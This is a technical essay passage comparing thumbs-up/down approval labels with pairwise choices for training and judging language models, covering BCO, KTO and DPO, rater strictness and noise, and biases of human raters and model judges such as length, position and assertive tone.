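Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat approvals as a classification problem. Their method, BCO, trains the language model so that its implicit reward predicts the label:

P(thumbs up) = S(r − δ)

Here r already includes the factor β. This looks very much like the approval formula Φ(μ − c), with r in the place of quality, the shift δ in the place of the criterion, and a logistic curve instead of a normal one. An ordinary statistical model would estimate δ from the labels, by finding the value that makes them most probable. BCO sets it by a rule:

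δ = ½ × (average r of thumbs-up responses + average r of thumbs-down responses)

The reason for the rule is a link to DPO. For any two numbers a and b, multiplying out shows that

S(a) × S(b) = 1/(1 + e^−a + e^−b + e^−(a+b))

which is always less than S(a + b), because S(a + b) lacks the two middle terms. Now let a = r₁ − δ for a thumbs-up response and b = δ − r₂ for a thumbs-down response to the same prompt. Their sum is r₁ − r₂, and δ has cancelled. The BCO loss on the two labels is therefore always greater than the DPO loss on the pair, so lowering the first puts a lower ceiling on the second. The ceiling is tightest when e^−a + e^−b is smallest, which happens when δ is midway between r₁ and r₂. If the rewards are 3 and 1, this sum is 2.77 with δ = 0 but only 0.74 with δ = 2.

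So Jung and colleagues chose δ to bring BCO closer to DPO, without trying to measure how strict the raters are. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that the two bread responses have implicit rewards equal to their qualities, 1 and 0, and equally many raters label each response. Then δ is 0.38 with lenient raters (c = −0.5) and 0.62 with strict raters (c = 1.5), so a two-unit change in the criterion moves δ by only about a quarter of a unit. δ always stays within the range of the rewards in the data, even if the raters approve almost everything or almost nothing.

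The proof also requires an approved and a rejected response to the same prompt. If the approved responses are mostly about baking and the rejected ones mostly about chest pain, there may be no such pairs, and then the link to DPO no longer holds.

Jung and colleagues criticise KTO's rule that z₀ can't be negative. As a model learns from a fixed set of responses, it moves away from the reference model, and the average implicit reward of those responses should fall below zero. Keeping the reference point at zero or above holds the model too close to where it started. BCO also gives more weight than KTO to surprising labels. If a response with r − δ = −3 gets a thumbs up, BCO gives it almost twice the weight of an approved response at δ. KTO gives an approved response equally far below z₀ less than a fifth of the weight of one at z₀. BCO is therefore better at learning from difficult examples,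 but it also learns more from a rater's mistakes.

### What a more lenient pool of raters changes

At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, and so are z₀ and δ. Each thumbs up then raises the probability of its response by the same push, and each thumbs down lowers it by that push. With equal weights, the average push on a response with approval rate p is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1:

| | Strict raters (c = 1.5) | Raters in between (c = 0.5) | Lenient raters (c = −0.5) |
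|---|---|---|---|
| Better response (μ = 1) | −0.38 | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Worse response (μ = 0) | −0.87 | −0.38 | +0.38 |

Training on approvals from strict raters makes the model less likely to give either response, while approvals from lenient raters make it more likely to give both. The better response always becomes more likely relative to the worse one, but the change is smaller when raters are very strict or very lenient.

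Pushing both responses in the same direction can do harm because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1. If both rated responses gain probability, unrated ones lose it, and some of those may be better. If strict raters disapprove of both, probability moves to unrated responses that may be worse. The shared part of the push would cancel on average if raters labelled many of the model's current responses to each prompt, but it doesn't cancel when they label only one response per prompt.

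The weights can correct for overall leniency. The lenient raters approve 81% of the responses, so a developer can give the two labels equal total weight by counting each thumbs down 4.3 times as much as a thumbs up. The pushes are then +0.64 for the better response and −0.64 for the worse one. Strict raters give the same result with the weights reversed. BCO's loss has much the same effect, because it averages the approved and the rejected responses separately.

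But the weights depend only on the total numbers of labels. If raters are lenient about baking and strict about chest pain, the approval rate across both topics can still be 50%, which leaves the weights at 1. Training then makes the worse response about baking more likely and the better one about chest pain less likely.

In an earlier version of the BCO paper, from 2024, Jung and colleagues addressed this by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response got a thumbs up. They then weighted the thumbs-down examples by the predicted odds. In the example, a thumbs down on baking would count 4.3 times and one on chest pain 0.23 times. The pushes would become ±0.64 for baking and ±0.15 for chest pain, with the right sign in all four cases.

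They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with helpfulness scores, by treating a top score as a thumbs up and any other score as a thumbs down. For responses by GPT-3.5 Turbo, tasks that resembled ordinary conversation had roughly balanced labels, while question-answering tasks had far fewer thumbs up. A small model trained without δ or the weighting won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. Adding only δ raised this to 13.8%, adding only the weighting raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. In two similar tests, KTO did not improve the small model. These models are long obsolete, but the result is direct evidence that unequal approval rates across prompts can hurt training.

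Responses about chest pain may get few approvals because raters are strict about the topic or because the model is bad at it. The classifier can't separate these causes, and the weighting treats them alike. That is fine for choosing among responses to one prompt, but it discards the information that the model needs more work on chest pain.

### Approvals made by splitting pairs

Published comparisons often favour KTO or BCO over DPO, or show little difference, but most of them used approvals that researchers had made from choices. The researchers split each pair into two examples, labelled the chosen response thumbs up and the rejected one thumbs down, and trained with KTO on these labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a "naive assumption", made for simplicity. *Humanline* (2025) also splits pairs this way, and doubles KTO's batch size so that both methods take the same number of training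 steps.

Splitting each pair into one thumbs up and one thumbs down hides the criterion problem. The approval rate is then 50% for prompts about baking, for prompts about chest pain and for every rater. The other response in the pair acts as the criterion, as each blank did in the proof of the area theorem, so the standard is stricter for some prompts only by chance, depending on which two responses were paired. These labels also put KTO at a disadvantage, because a good response gets a thumbs down if the other response was better.

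In the 2024 experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback data, KTO scored 53.5 and DPO 40.0 on a test of school mathematics, and KTO scored 52.6 and DPO 44.1 on a reasoning test. The two methods differed by less than a point on two other tests. These scores are now of historical interest, but they led many developers to take binary labels seriously.

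Ethayarajh and colleagues wondered whether KTO was secretly benefiting from pairs, and checked in two ways. They threw away up to 90% of the thumbs-up examples and reweighted the rest, and KTO still outperformed DPO. They also kept only one response per prompt. On a dataset called OpenAssistant, this version won 63% of comparisons with reference responses, against 60% for DPO, despite having 72% less data. (The margins of error overlap.)

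In both checks, the labels still came from comparisons, even where one response in a pair had been removed. A response that won its pair kept its thumbs up, and if the researchers picked at random which response to keep, each prompt was still equally likely to get either label. The first check removed many of the thumbs up, but at random with respect to the prompt, and the researchers knew how many. The experiments show that KTO copes with missing partners and unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, but they don't test what happens when raters demand more on some prompts than on others.

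In the BCO paper, BCO performed about as well as DPO on two datasets of split pairs, and KTO usually did worse than DPO. The paper's 2025 revision also includes a more realistic test on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had scored each response for helpfulness. Jung and colleagues turned the top score into a thumbs up and all lower scores into a thumbs down. BCO beat DPO on all four language models they trained, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

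These labels do reflect an absolute standard, so both responses to a prompt could get a thumbs down. But Jung and colleagues wanted to use the same prompts for all methods, and DPO can't learn from ties, so they left out prompts whose two responses had equal scores. This excluded prompts with two top scores, so no prompt in the data had two thumbs up, though such prompts would be common with lenient raters or easy questions.

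Ratings from model judges, language models that stand in for human raters, show how common ties can be. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 model judges rate single responses from 5,000 pairs. On a ten-point scale, some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average rating between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the chosen response higher in 50% of pairs and the two responses equally in another 42%. Converting such ratings to thumbs-up or thumbs-down would merge neighbouring grades and produce still more ties, whereas splitting each pair into a thumbs-up for the chosen response and a thumbs-down for the rejected one would produce none.

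Software is a cleaner case because tests can apply the same standard to every program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO, trained on pairs of a passing and a failing program, with KTO, trained on single programs from the same pool labeled pass or fail. In one comparison on seven measures, KTO scored higher on five, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Harder problems have lower pass rates, so there was probably still some prompt-level offset. Human raters whose standards shift would add another source of error that these tests can't have.

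### Noisy labels and personal labels

Several newer methods are designed to handle errors in feedback, but not shifts in the criterion. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that no earlier alignment method would produce the same model from severely mislabelled data as from correctly labelled data, and they offer a variant of DPO that does. The variant also estimates which labels are wrong. They used it to find substantial noise in widely used datasets, and removing the suspect labels improved the results of several training methods.

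*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that its loss still improved the model when up to 40% of choices were flipped at random. Flipping 20% of thumbs labels at random pulls every approval rate towards 50%. But if a rater becomes more lenient and their criterion drops from 0.5 to −0.5, every label that changes goes from thumbs down to thumbs up. This affects 24% of the labels on the better bread response and 38% of those on the worse one. A method that assumes equal errors in both directions would model these changes incorrectly.

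Another recent variant uses binary labels to make a model write like a particular person. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a user's own past texts as thumbs up and other people's texts as thumbs down. Nobody has rejected the other texts, and many of them have qualities that the user shares, such as correct grammar or a sensible summary. Standard KTO and BCO penalise those qualities too. On a test of writing product reviews, training only on the user's own texts scored 0.319 for overlap with what the user wrote, compared with 0.298 for KTO and 0.315 for BCO.

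Ma and colleagues correct for this by treating other people's texts as a mixture. Suppose a share α of them could just as well have come from the user. The average loss on the truly different texts is then

(average loss on other people's texts − α × average loss on the user's texts) / (1 − α)

where both averages treat the texts as thumbs down. If they are 0.8 and 1.1 and α is 0.4, the corrected loss is 0.6. With this correction and a change to δ, the review score rose to 0.353, which also beat a DPO-based method at 0.335.

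Ma and colleagues change how δ is computed to handle unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They say that BCO in practice averages all the rewards in a batch together, so δ drifts towards the average reward of the more common label. Suppose thumbs-up responses have an average reward of 1 and thumbs-down responses an average of −1. If 90% of the labels are thumbs up, the joint average is 0.8, although the midpoint is 0. A more lenient pool of raters would therefore raise δ, even though their criterion is lower. Ma and colleagues instead keep a running average for each label and use the midpoint of the two, which made training more stable when the numbers were unequal and the user had written little.

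The mixture idea might also help with strict raters, who reject many decent responses, but a developer would need to know what share of the rejected responses is decent. Ma and colleagues estimate α from the similarity between users' texts. Thumbs labels don't allow a similar estimate, because the share depends on where the raters set their criterion.

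## Experiments that put ratings and choices side by side

Several research teams have collected both ratings and choices and compared the results. Only one, which used short clips of simulated robots, asked people for a plain good-or-bad rating. The others used five- or seven-point scales. These scales also require cut-offs between ratings (six for a seven-point scale), but unlike a thumbs up or down, they record how good or bad something seemed. A result that favours ratings on these scales may therefore not apply to approval ratings.

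### How often ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. Four people judged each response or pair, and the main analysis combined three of their judgments. To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues converted the two ratings in each pair into a preference, so a 5 against a 4 counted as a win and two 5s as a tie. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

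| | Choice: equal | Choice: first response | Choice: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first response higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second response higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both kinds of label on 42,000 pairs, they disagreed on 58%. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures. The later GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed on about 50% of pairs.

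Most of the disagreement between the people's ratings and their choices involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Ratings matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched those of others. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the choices by the same rule gives 63.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second figure combines three people's judgments on both sides, which should reduce the noise and raise the agreement.

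### Criterion, noise or different qualities

A rating and a choice can disagree because of the cut-offs a rater uses to assign ratings. As with thumbs labels, fixed cut-offs can give two responses the same rating even when the rater prefers one, but they can't give the less preferred response the higher rating. Cut-offs can cause that reversal only if they move between the two ratings, or if different raters with different cut-offs rate the two responses.

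Noise can cause disagreement even if the criterion never moves. The rater in the bread example picks the yeast response over the flour response 76% of the time. If this rater makes the choice twice, with fresh impressions each time, the two choices differ in 36% of cases. Now suppose the rater gives each response a thumbs up or down, with the criterion halfway between them, and makes a choice on another day. The approvals tie in 43% of pairs and contradict the choice in almost 19%, so the two formats disagree 61% of the time. That is slightly more than the crowdworkers' 59%, though this rater has one steady criterion and one idea of quality. (The example isn't a model of the crowdworkers, who had a longer scale and whose labels were combined, but it shows that a large disagreement needs no special explanation.)

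The more worrying possibility is that people look for different things in the two formats. The average quality they assign to each response would then depend on the format, and collecting more labels wouldn't remove the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because of the reasons raters gave. One instruction called for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words whose answer was "PersonX". The first response asked who was better at peeling oranges, but included the answer. The second told a long story about two people and an orange. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, one of them because the other response was "kind of boring in comparison". People who rated the responses separately gave the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke the rules, and gave the first response 4, 4 and 5.

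This looks like a real change in priorities, but the raters and the choosers were different people, and a few examples can't show how common such changes are. Bansal and colleagues also found that ratings and choices disagreed more often when the two responses had similar ratings. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.28 points when the choice contradicted them and 1.58 when it matched. They suggest that a single quality, such as accuracy, can more easily decide the choice when the ratings are close. Random noise would produce the same pattern, because it can more easily reverse a small difference.

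In a further test, people saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings ordered the responses differently than the separate ratings had. The scale was the same length both times, so its length can't explain the disagreement. Seeing the other response may have changed what people noticed, as Bansal and colleagues believe. Testing this would require knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree with each other. If that figure were also about 58%, seeing the other response would have made no difference.

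### When the evaluation format changes the winner

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. They used each one to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people made choices, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings-trained reward model 39.2%, and those selected by the choice-trained one 45.1%. When people rated the responses separately, the ratings-trained reward model did better, improving on ordinary Alpaca by 5 points compared with 4.3 for the choice-trained one.

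So the choice-trained reward model led by 5.9 points when people chose between responses and trailed by 0.7 when they rated each one. With 553 instructions, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 3 points if the rates are independent. The 0.7-point deficit could easily be chance, and the 5.9-point lead is only about twice its standard error. The human results therefore suggest that the evaluation format matters, but they don't establish that it changes the winner.

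The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a repeat with a different type of reward model, the one trained on ratings led by 5.7 points on ratings and trailed by 3.4 on choices. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into pairs so both reward models could be trained the same way, and the winner still depended on the evaluation format. Noise tends to shrink a lead rather than reverse it, and a judge who becomes stricter overall is stricter about both models, so GPT-3.5 probably did reward different qualities in the two formats. But GPT-3.5 also supplied all the training labels, so each reward model may have learned what GPT-3.5 rewarded in one format and then scored well when GPT-3.5 used that format again.

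### Agreement between raters and with themselves

Asking the same person the same question twice measures noise directly. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) did this with German-to-English translations of talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Each group judged a quarter of its material twice.

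Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| | Five-point ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising each rater's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters, after dropping the less consistent ones | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |

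Standardising means subtracting each rater's average rating and dividing by that rater's spread, which puts strict and lenient raters on the same scale. The rise in α from 0.23 to 0.28 gives a rough idea of how much stable differences in strictness matter. If α is the share of all variation that comes from the translations themselves, differences between raters' habits made up about 18% of the variation. That is substantial, but most of the disagreement remained after Kreutzer and colleagues removed these differences.

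People repeated their own choices more consistently than their own ratings, but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). They were also much more consistent with themselves than with one another, which suggests that many had settled personal preferences, perhaps about which kinds of translation error matter most. A forced choice removes the effect of how strictly each person rates, but people with different preferences may still choose different responses.

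The last row of the table favours ratings, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites it as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But that row depends on the eight people in one group and five in the other who remained after Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the least consistent people, using a different threshold for each group. When they dropped the most disputed translations instead, choices scored slightly higher than ratings, at 0.35 against 0.32. Without any filtering or standardising, the two formats scored almost the same.

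Ratings had a clearer advantage in training. Reward models trained on ratings predicted the quality of new translations better, with a correlation of 0.22 against 0.13 for those trained on choices. Translation systems trained with these reward models improved from 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, to 28.1 with ratings and 27.8 with choices. Kreutzer and colleagues present this as evidence that reliable labels are easier to learn from.

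Their control experiment suggests another reason. They replaced the human labels with artificial ones calculated from reference translations, and ratings still did better than choices by a similar margin. The artificial labels contained no human inconsistency, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the ratings' finer grades, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label would lose, or the way the reward model learned from the ratings.

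### The same people using both formats

The comparisons of chatbot responses and translations used different people for each format. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) had the same 100 people use both. Each person watched ten pairs of videos of an animated figure that made computer-generated gestures while it spoke. They judged each pair twice, once by rating how human-like each video was from 1 to 5, and once by choosing the more human-like video or calling the two equal. Half the people started with the ratings and half with the choices.

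Choices were more reliable than ratings here. The average of 12 people's judgments had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. For one person's judgment, a different measure of agreement was 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings. Both formats led to the same conclusion about which gesture-generating models were better, and both showed a larger difference where an earlier study had shown a larger difference.

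The reliability figures measure absolute agreement, so if one person rates every video a point higher than another does, the ratings count as less reliable even if both people put the videos in the same order. Such differences don't affect choices. Part of the gap between 0.62 and 0.77 may therefore come from measuring absolute agreement, and standardising each person's ratings, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, might have narrowed it.

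### What happens with only two grades

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment with true binary ratings. Twenty people trained simulated robots by watching clips one or two seconds long. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, with the order of the two tasks randomized. A reward model learned from the labels and trained the robot while the person was still labeling. Because each robot produced new clips as it learned, the experiment compares the resulting robots, not the labels.

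Seven people each trained robots both ways on running and swimming, the two tasks with a measurable score. The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better. White and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three best participants in each task, but they picked out those participants afterwards, which makes that result much weaker.

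The conditions favored approvals. Each reward model was trained on one person's ratings, so strict and lenient raters were never mixed. The method also adjusted for that person's strictness. It ranked the clips by predicted score and set the boundary between good and bad so that it counted as many clips good as the person had. This corrects for a fixed criterion but not for one that drifts, and White and colleagues mention tiredness and wandering attention as unsolved problems.

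One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight grades on the running task, with three runs per scale. Scales with three to seven grades worked better than those with two or eight. Two grades may record too little information, and eight may be too many for a person to use consistently.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared rating scales for chatbot responses. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany whether responses were toxic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then trained seven language models on three versions of these 5,475 ratings. The original five-point version reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's measure, a three-point version by 0.225 and a binary version by 0.198. The five-point scale thus produced a 22% larger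 reduction than the binary one.

But Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging grades people had already given, not by asking anyone a binary question. For the binary version they also dropped every neutral rating, so it had fewer labels as well as coarser ones. People with only two buttons would have had to assign their neutral cases to one of them, and which one would have depended on their criterion. The experiment shows what is lost by discarding grades after they are collected. It didn't include human choices, so it doesn't show whether binary ratings are better or worse than choices.

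### A 4.5-fold difference in noise

The largest published advantage for choices is in *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training a language model through contests against other models. *Elo-Evolve* reports that a model judge's ratings are 4.5 times as noisy as its choices. Experts had graded 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. The judge, Qwen3-14B, rated each piece five times and compared 1,037 pairs.

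To express the noise of the ratings in the experts' units, Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted the judge's rating from the experts' grade. The slope was 0.028, so a piece that the experts placed a whole grade higher got only 0.028 more from the judge. The typical error around the line was 0.707. Comparing two ratings multiplies the error by √2, and dividing by the slope converts it into expert grades:

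√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

For choices, they estimated the noise from the judge's accuracy. When two pieces were one grade apart, the judge picked the better one 55.1% of the time, which corresponds to a noise of 7.85 in Thurstone's model. Dividing their unrounded figure of 35.65 by 7.85 gives 4.5.

The ratio is so large because the slope is close to zero. The experts' grades explained only 0.3% of the variation in the judge's ratings. The size of the error suggests that the line was fitted to one average rating per piece. If so, the slope is less than two standard errors from zero, and the true ratio could be anything from about 2 to infinity. The ratio also depends on which pairs are compared. When two pieces were four grades apart, the judge chose correctly only 56.2% of the time, which corresponds to a noise of 25.53 and a ratio of 1.4.

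The difference is much smaller when measured by accuracy. With a noise of 35.65, ratings would correctly order two pieces one grade apart 51% of the time, compared with 55% for choices, so this judge could hardly recognise good creative writing in either format. Zhao and colleagues found a real advantage for choices on pairs one to three grades apart, but the figure of 4.5 describes one weak judge on one difficult task.

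### Time and cost

The people training robots gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 choices a minute, which is about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per choice. White and colleagues count this in favour of ratings, but each choice covers two clips. Rating both would have taken about 8.6 seconds, so a choice took about 19% less time.

In Wolfert and colleagues' study of gestures, people took 25 seconds to choose between two videos, again about 19% less than the 31 seconds they took to rate both. They could play the two videos at once when choosing but not when rating, so the page layout may explain some of the difference. Wolfert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged physical strength from pictures of men's bodies, which found that choices were 67% faster than ratings.

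By the earlier figures, two approval ratings carry as much information about a small difference in quality as one choice when the criterion for approval matches the responses' own quality. At the speeds in the robot experiment, choices would then yield about 24% more information per minute than approval ratings, or 80% more if the criterion were one unit away from the responses' quality. The time saving is probably smaller for long chatbot responses, because most of the time goes into reading, and a person has to read both responses either way.

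Ratings become cheaper relative to choices when a prompt has many responses, because each rating counts in several comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for about 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for about 46,500 choices, which included asking about each pair in both orders. At those prices, rating five responses to one prompt costs about 3 cents, while comparing all ten possible pairs costs about 13 cents. A developer could compare only some of the pairs, but would then learn less about the others.

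It isn't clear which format people find easier. White and colleagues report that choices felt more demanding and discouraging than ratings. Among the translators, the choosers scored their task an average of 5.7 for ease on a ten-point scale, and the raters scored theirs 4.8. In the gesture study, 56% preferred choices, but that majority could easily be due to chance.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

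To tell apart the effects of the criterion, noise and a change in priorities, the same people should judge the same responses at least twice in each format, several days apart so that they don't just repeat remembered answers. Approval ratings should be thumbs up or down rather than seven-point scores. The order should be random, and the same few responses should appear at the start and end of each session to reveal drift.

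The repeated choices would show how noisy people's impressions are, because a choice has no criterion. The approvals would show how strict each person is, and if they were noisier than the choices, that would suggest the person's criterion moves. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann used the same logic to compare confidence ratings with choices in memory tests. Together, these estimates can be used to predict how often a person's approvals should tie two responses or contradict their choice between them, if quality means the same thing in both formats. If contradictions are clearly more common than predicted, people are probably attending to different qualities in the two formats.

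A third condition would help to find the reason. People would see both responses together but give each its own thumbs up or down. If these approvals matched the choices better than approvals of single responses did, even after allowing for noise and strictness, seeing the other response would be changing what people look for.

There is a simpler check for studies that report correlations. If r₁ is the correlation between two rounds of ratings and r₂ the correlation between two rounds of choices, and the errors are independent, then the correlation between ratings and choices should be at most about

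√(r₁ × r₂)

The gesture study allows a rough version of this check. With reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.77, the limit is 0.69. Wolfert and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.46 between the formats, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66 if the scores follow a bell curve. On average, about 17 people judged each pair rather than 12, which would raise the limit to about 0.76. The correlation is still close to that limit, so people seem to have judged the gestures by much the same standard in both formats. But they judged the same videos twice in one sitting, and remembering their first answers could have raised the correlation.

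For single labels, the limit can be very low. Treating the translators' agreement with themselves (0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices) as a correlation gives a limit of 0.45. One rating and one choice would then match poorly even if every translator used the same standard in both formats.

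## Biases that a forced choice keeps or adds

A forced choice cancels anything that changes the perceived quality of both responses equally. A liking for long answers doesn't cancel, because it raises one response and not its rival. Write b for such a response-specific bias, and let μ now stand for the mean quality the rater would perceive without it. Then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A + b_A − μ_B − b_B)/√2)

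If b_A and b_B are equal, they cancel, as c does. Otherwise, the difference between them affects the choice as much as an equal difference in quality would.

In the bread example, the response that blames the flour is much longer than the one that blames the yeast. Suppose its length adds 1.5 to its perceived quality:

| | No length bias | Length bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast response wins the choice | 76% | 36% |
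| Lenient rater (c = 0.5) approves yeast / flour | 69% / 31% | 69% / 84% |
| Strict rater (c = 1.5) approves yeast / flour | 31% / 7% | 31% / 50% |

The worse response now wins in both formats, whatever the criterion, because the bias is larger than the one-unit gap in quality. More labels can't reveal the problem, since every label depends only on the sum μ + b. To separate μ from b, a developer has to change the length without changing the content, or measure quality in some other way.

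People tend to choose longer responses. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people wrote prompts and picked their favourite from four models' responses. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, human annotators chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and model judges chose it 64.9% of the time. But longer responses often contain more useful information, so these figures reflect differences in quality as well as bias.

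Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) avoided this problem in *The Silent Judge* by changing only a label, not the text. They told model judges that one response dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. GPT-4o picked the first response in 72% of 100 pairs when that response had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one. If the pairs were evenly matched, then by the formula the newer date's advantage is about 0.55, more than half the gap between the two bread responses. The judge's written explanations never mentioned the dates.

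### How comparison enlarges small differences

The bias described so far distorts approval ratings and forced choices equally. But a forced choice can give a small, irrelevant difference between two responses more influence than it would have on the rating of a single response.

One reason a forced choice can amplify a bias is purely statistical. Errors that two impressions share cancel in a choice, and two nearly identical texts share almost all their errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and a share s of its variance is common to both, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − s)). For a response and a copy of it in a more confident tone, with s = 0.98, this is 0.2, compared with 1.41 for independent errors. If confidence adds 0.2 to perceived quality, the confident copy wins 84% of the time. A rater who sees the responses separately, and whose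 criterion for approval is at the original's quality, approves the confident copy 58% of the time and the original 50%. The same cancellation would help the rater notice a tiny real improvement.

Comparison may also make b itself larger. A rater can miss a confident tone in a single response but notice it beside a hesitant one. If the rater has to pick a winner and sees no other difference, they have only tone to base the choice on.

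Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four model judges for this kind of distraction. They started with responses by six older chatbots to 80 questions and recorded which response in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and even the mistakes unchanged. The judges compared the responses in both orders, with ties allowed, and also scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The rewrite turned the loser into the winner in about 35% of pairs when judges compared responses, but in only 9% when they scored them.

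The average flip rates for the three styles were almost identical, at 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Perhaps many of these choices would have flipped after a newer model's rewrite in any style. A neutral rewrite would help test this.

A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues makes it less likely that scores resist distraction because they hardly respond to anything. Each prompt had three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the judges had to assess only whether a response followed them. Without added assertiveness, judges using either format usually identified the response that followed all three. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, the choices became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. The scores stayed about as accurate as before, so they did respond to how well the responses followed the instructions.

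Judges of recorded speech provide a more extreme case. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, added a second of silence to each end of 80 clips. One judge, UniSRM, gave 86% of the padded clips the same score as the originals. When it compared the two versions, the padded one won only 6.9% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

Three other judges showed no significant preference in this comparison. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the reverse pattern. It scored padded clips about half a point higher on a ten-point scale, but its choices stayed near 50%. The result for silence is therefore specific to UniSRM. Loudness affected choices more consistently. All five judges that could compare clips favoured a version that was 6 decibels louder, by an average of 58% to 42%, though most of their separate scores showed no clear increase.

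An unchanged score on a five-point scale doesn't prove that a judge ignored the silence or the volume, since a real improvement of the same size might also have left the score unchanged. Huo and colleagues therefore see the sensitivity of comparisons as both useful and risky. Neither their study nor Tripathi and colleagues' had people judge the same material in both formats, so it remains unclear how much more easily comparison distracts human raters.

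### Which response comes first

A forced choice adds a bias that a rating of a single response can't have, which is favoring a response because of its position. People comparing chatbot responses may have little of this bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people shown two responses in random order chose the second almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. The even split could still hide individuals who favor opposite positions.

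*PRIMEAPE* showed each pair to twelve model judges in both orders. A judge that decides by position picks whichever response comes first both times, or whichever comes second, and so contradicts itself. The table shows five of the judges and the average for all twelve.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Picks the first position twice | Picks the second position twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 2% | 3% |
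| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 46% | 4% |
| Average of all twelve | 65% | 15% | 4% |

In the remaining pairs, the judge called a tie in one order but not in the other.

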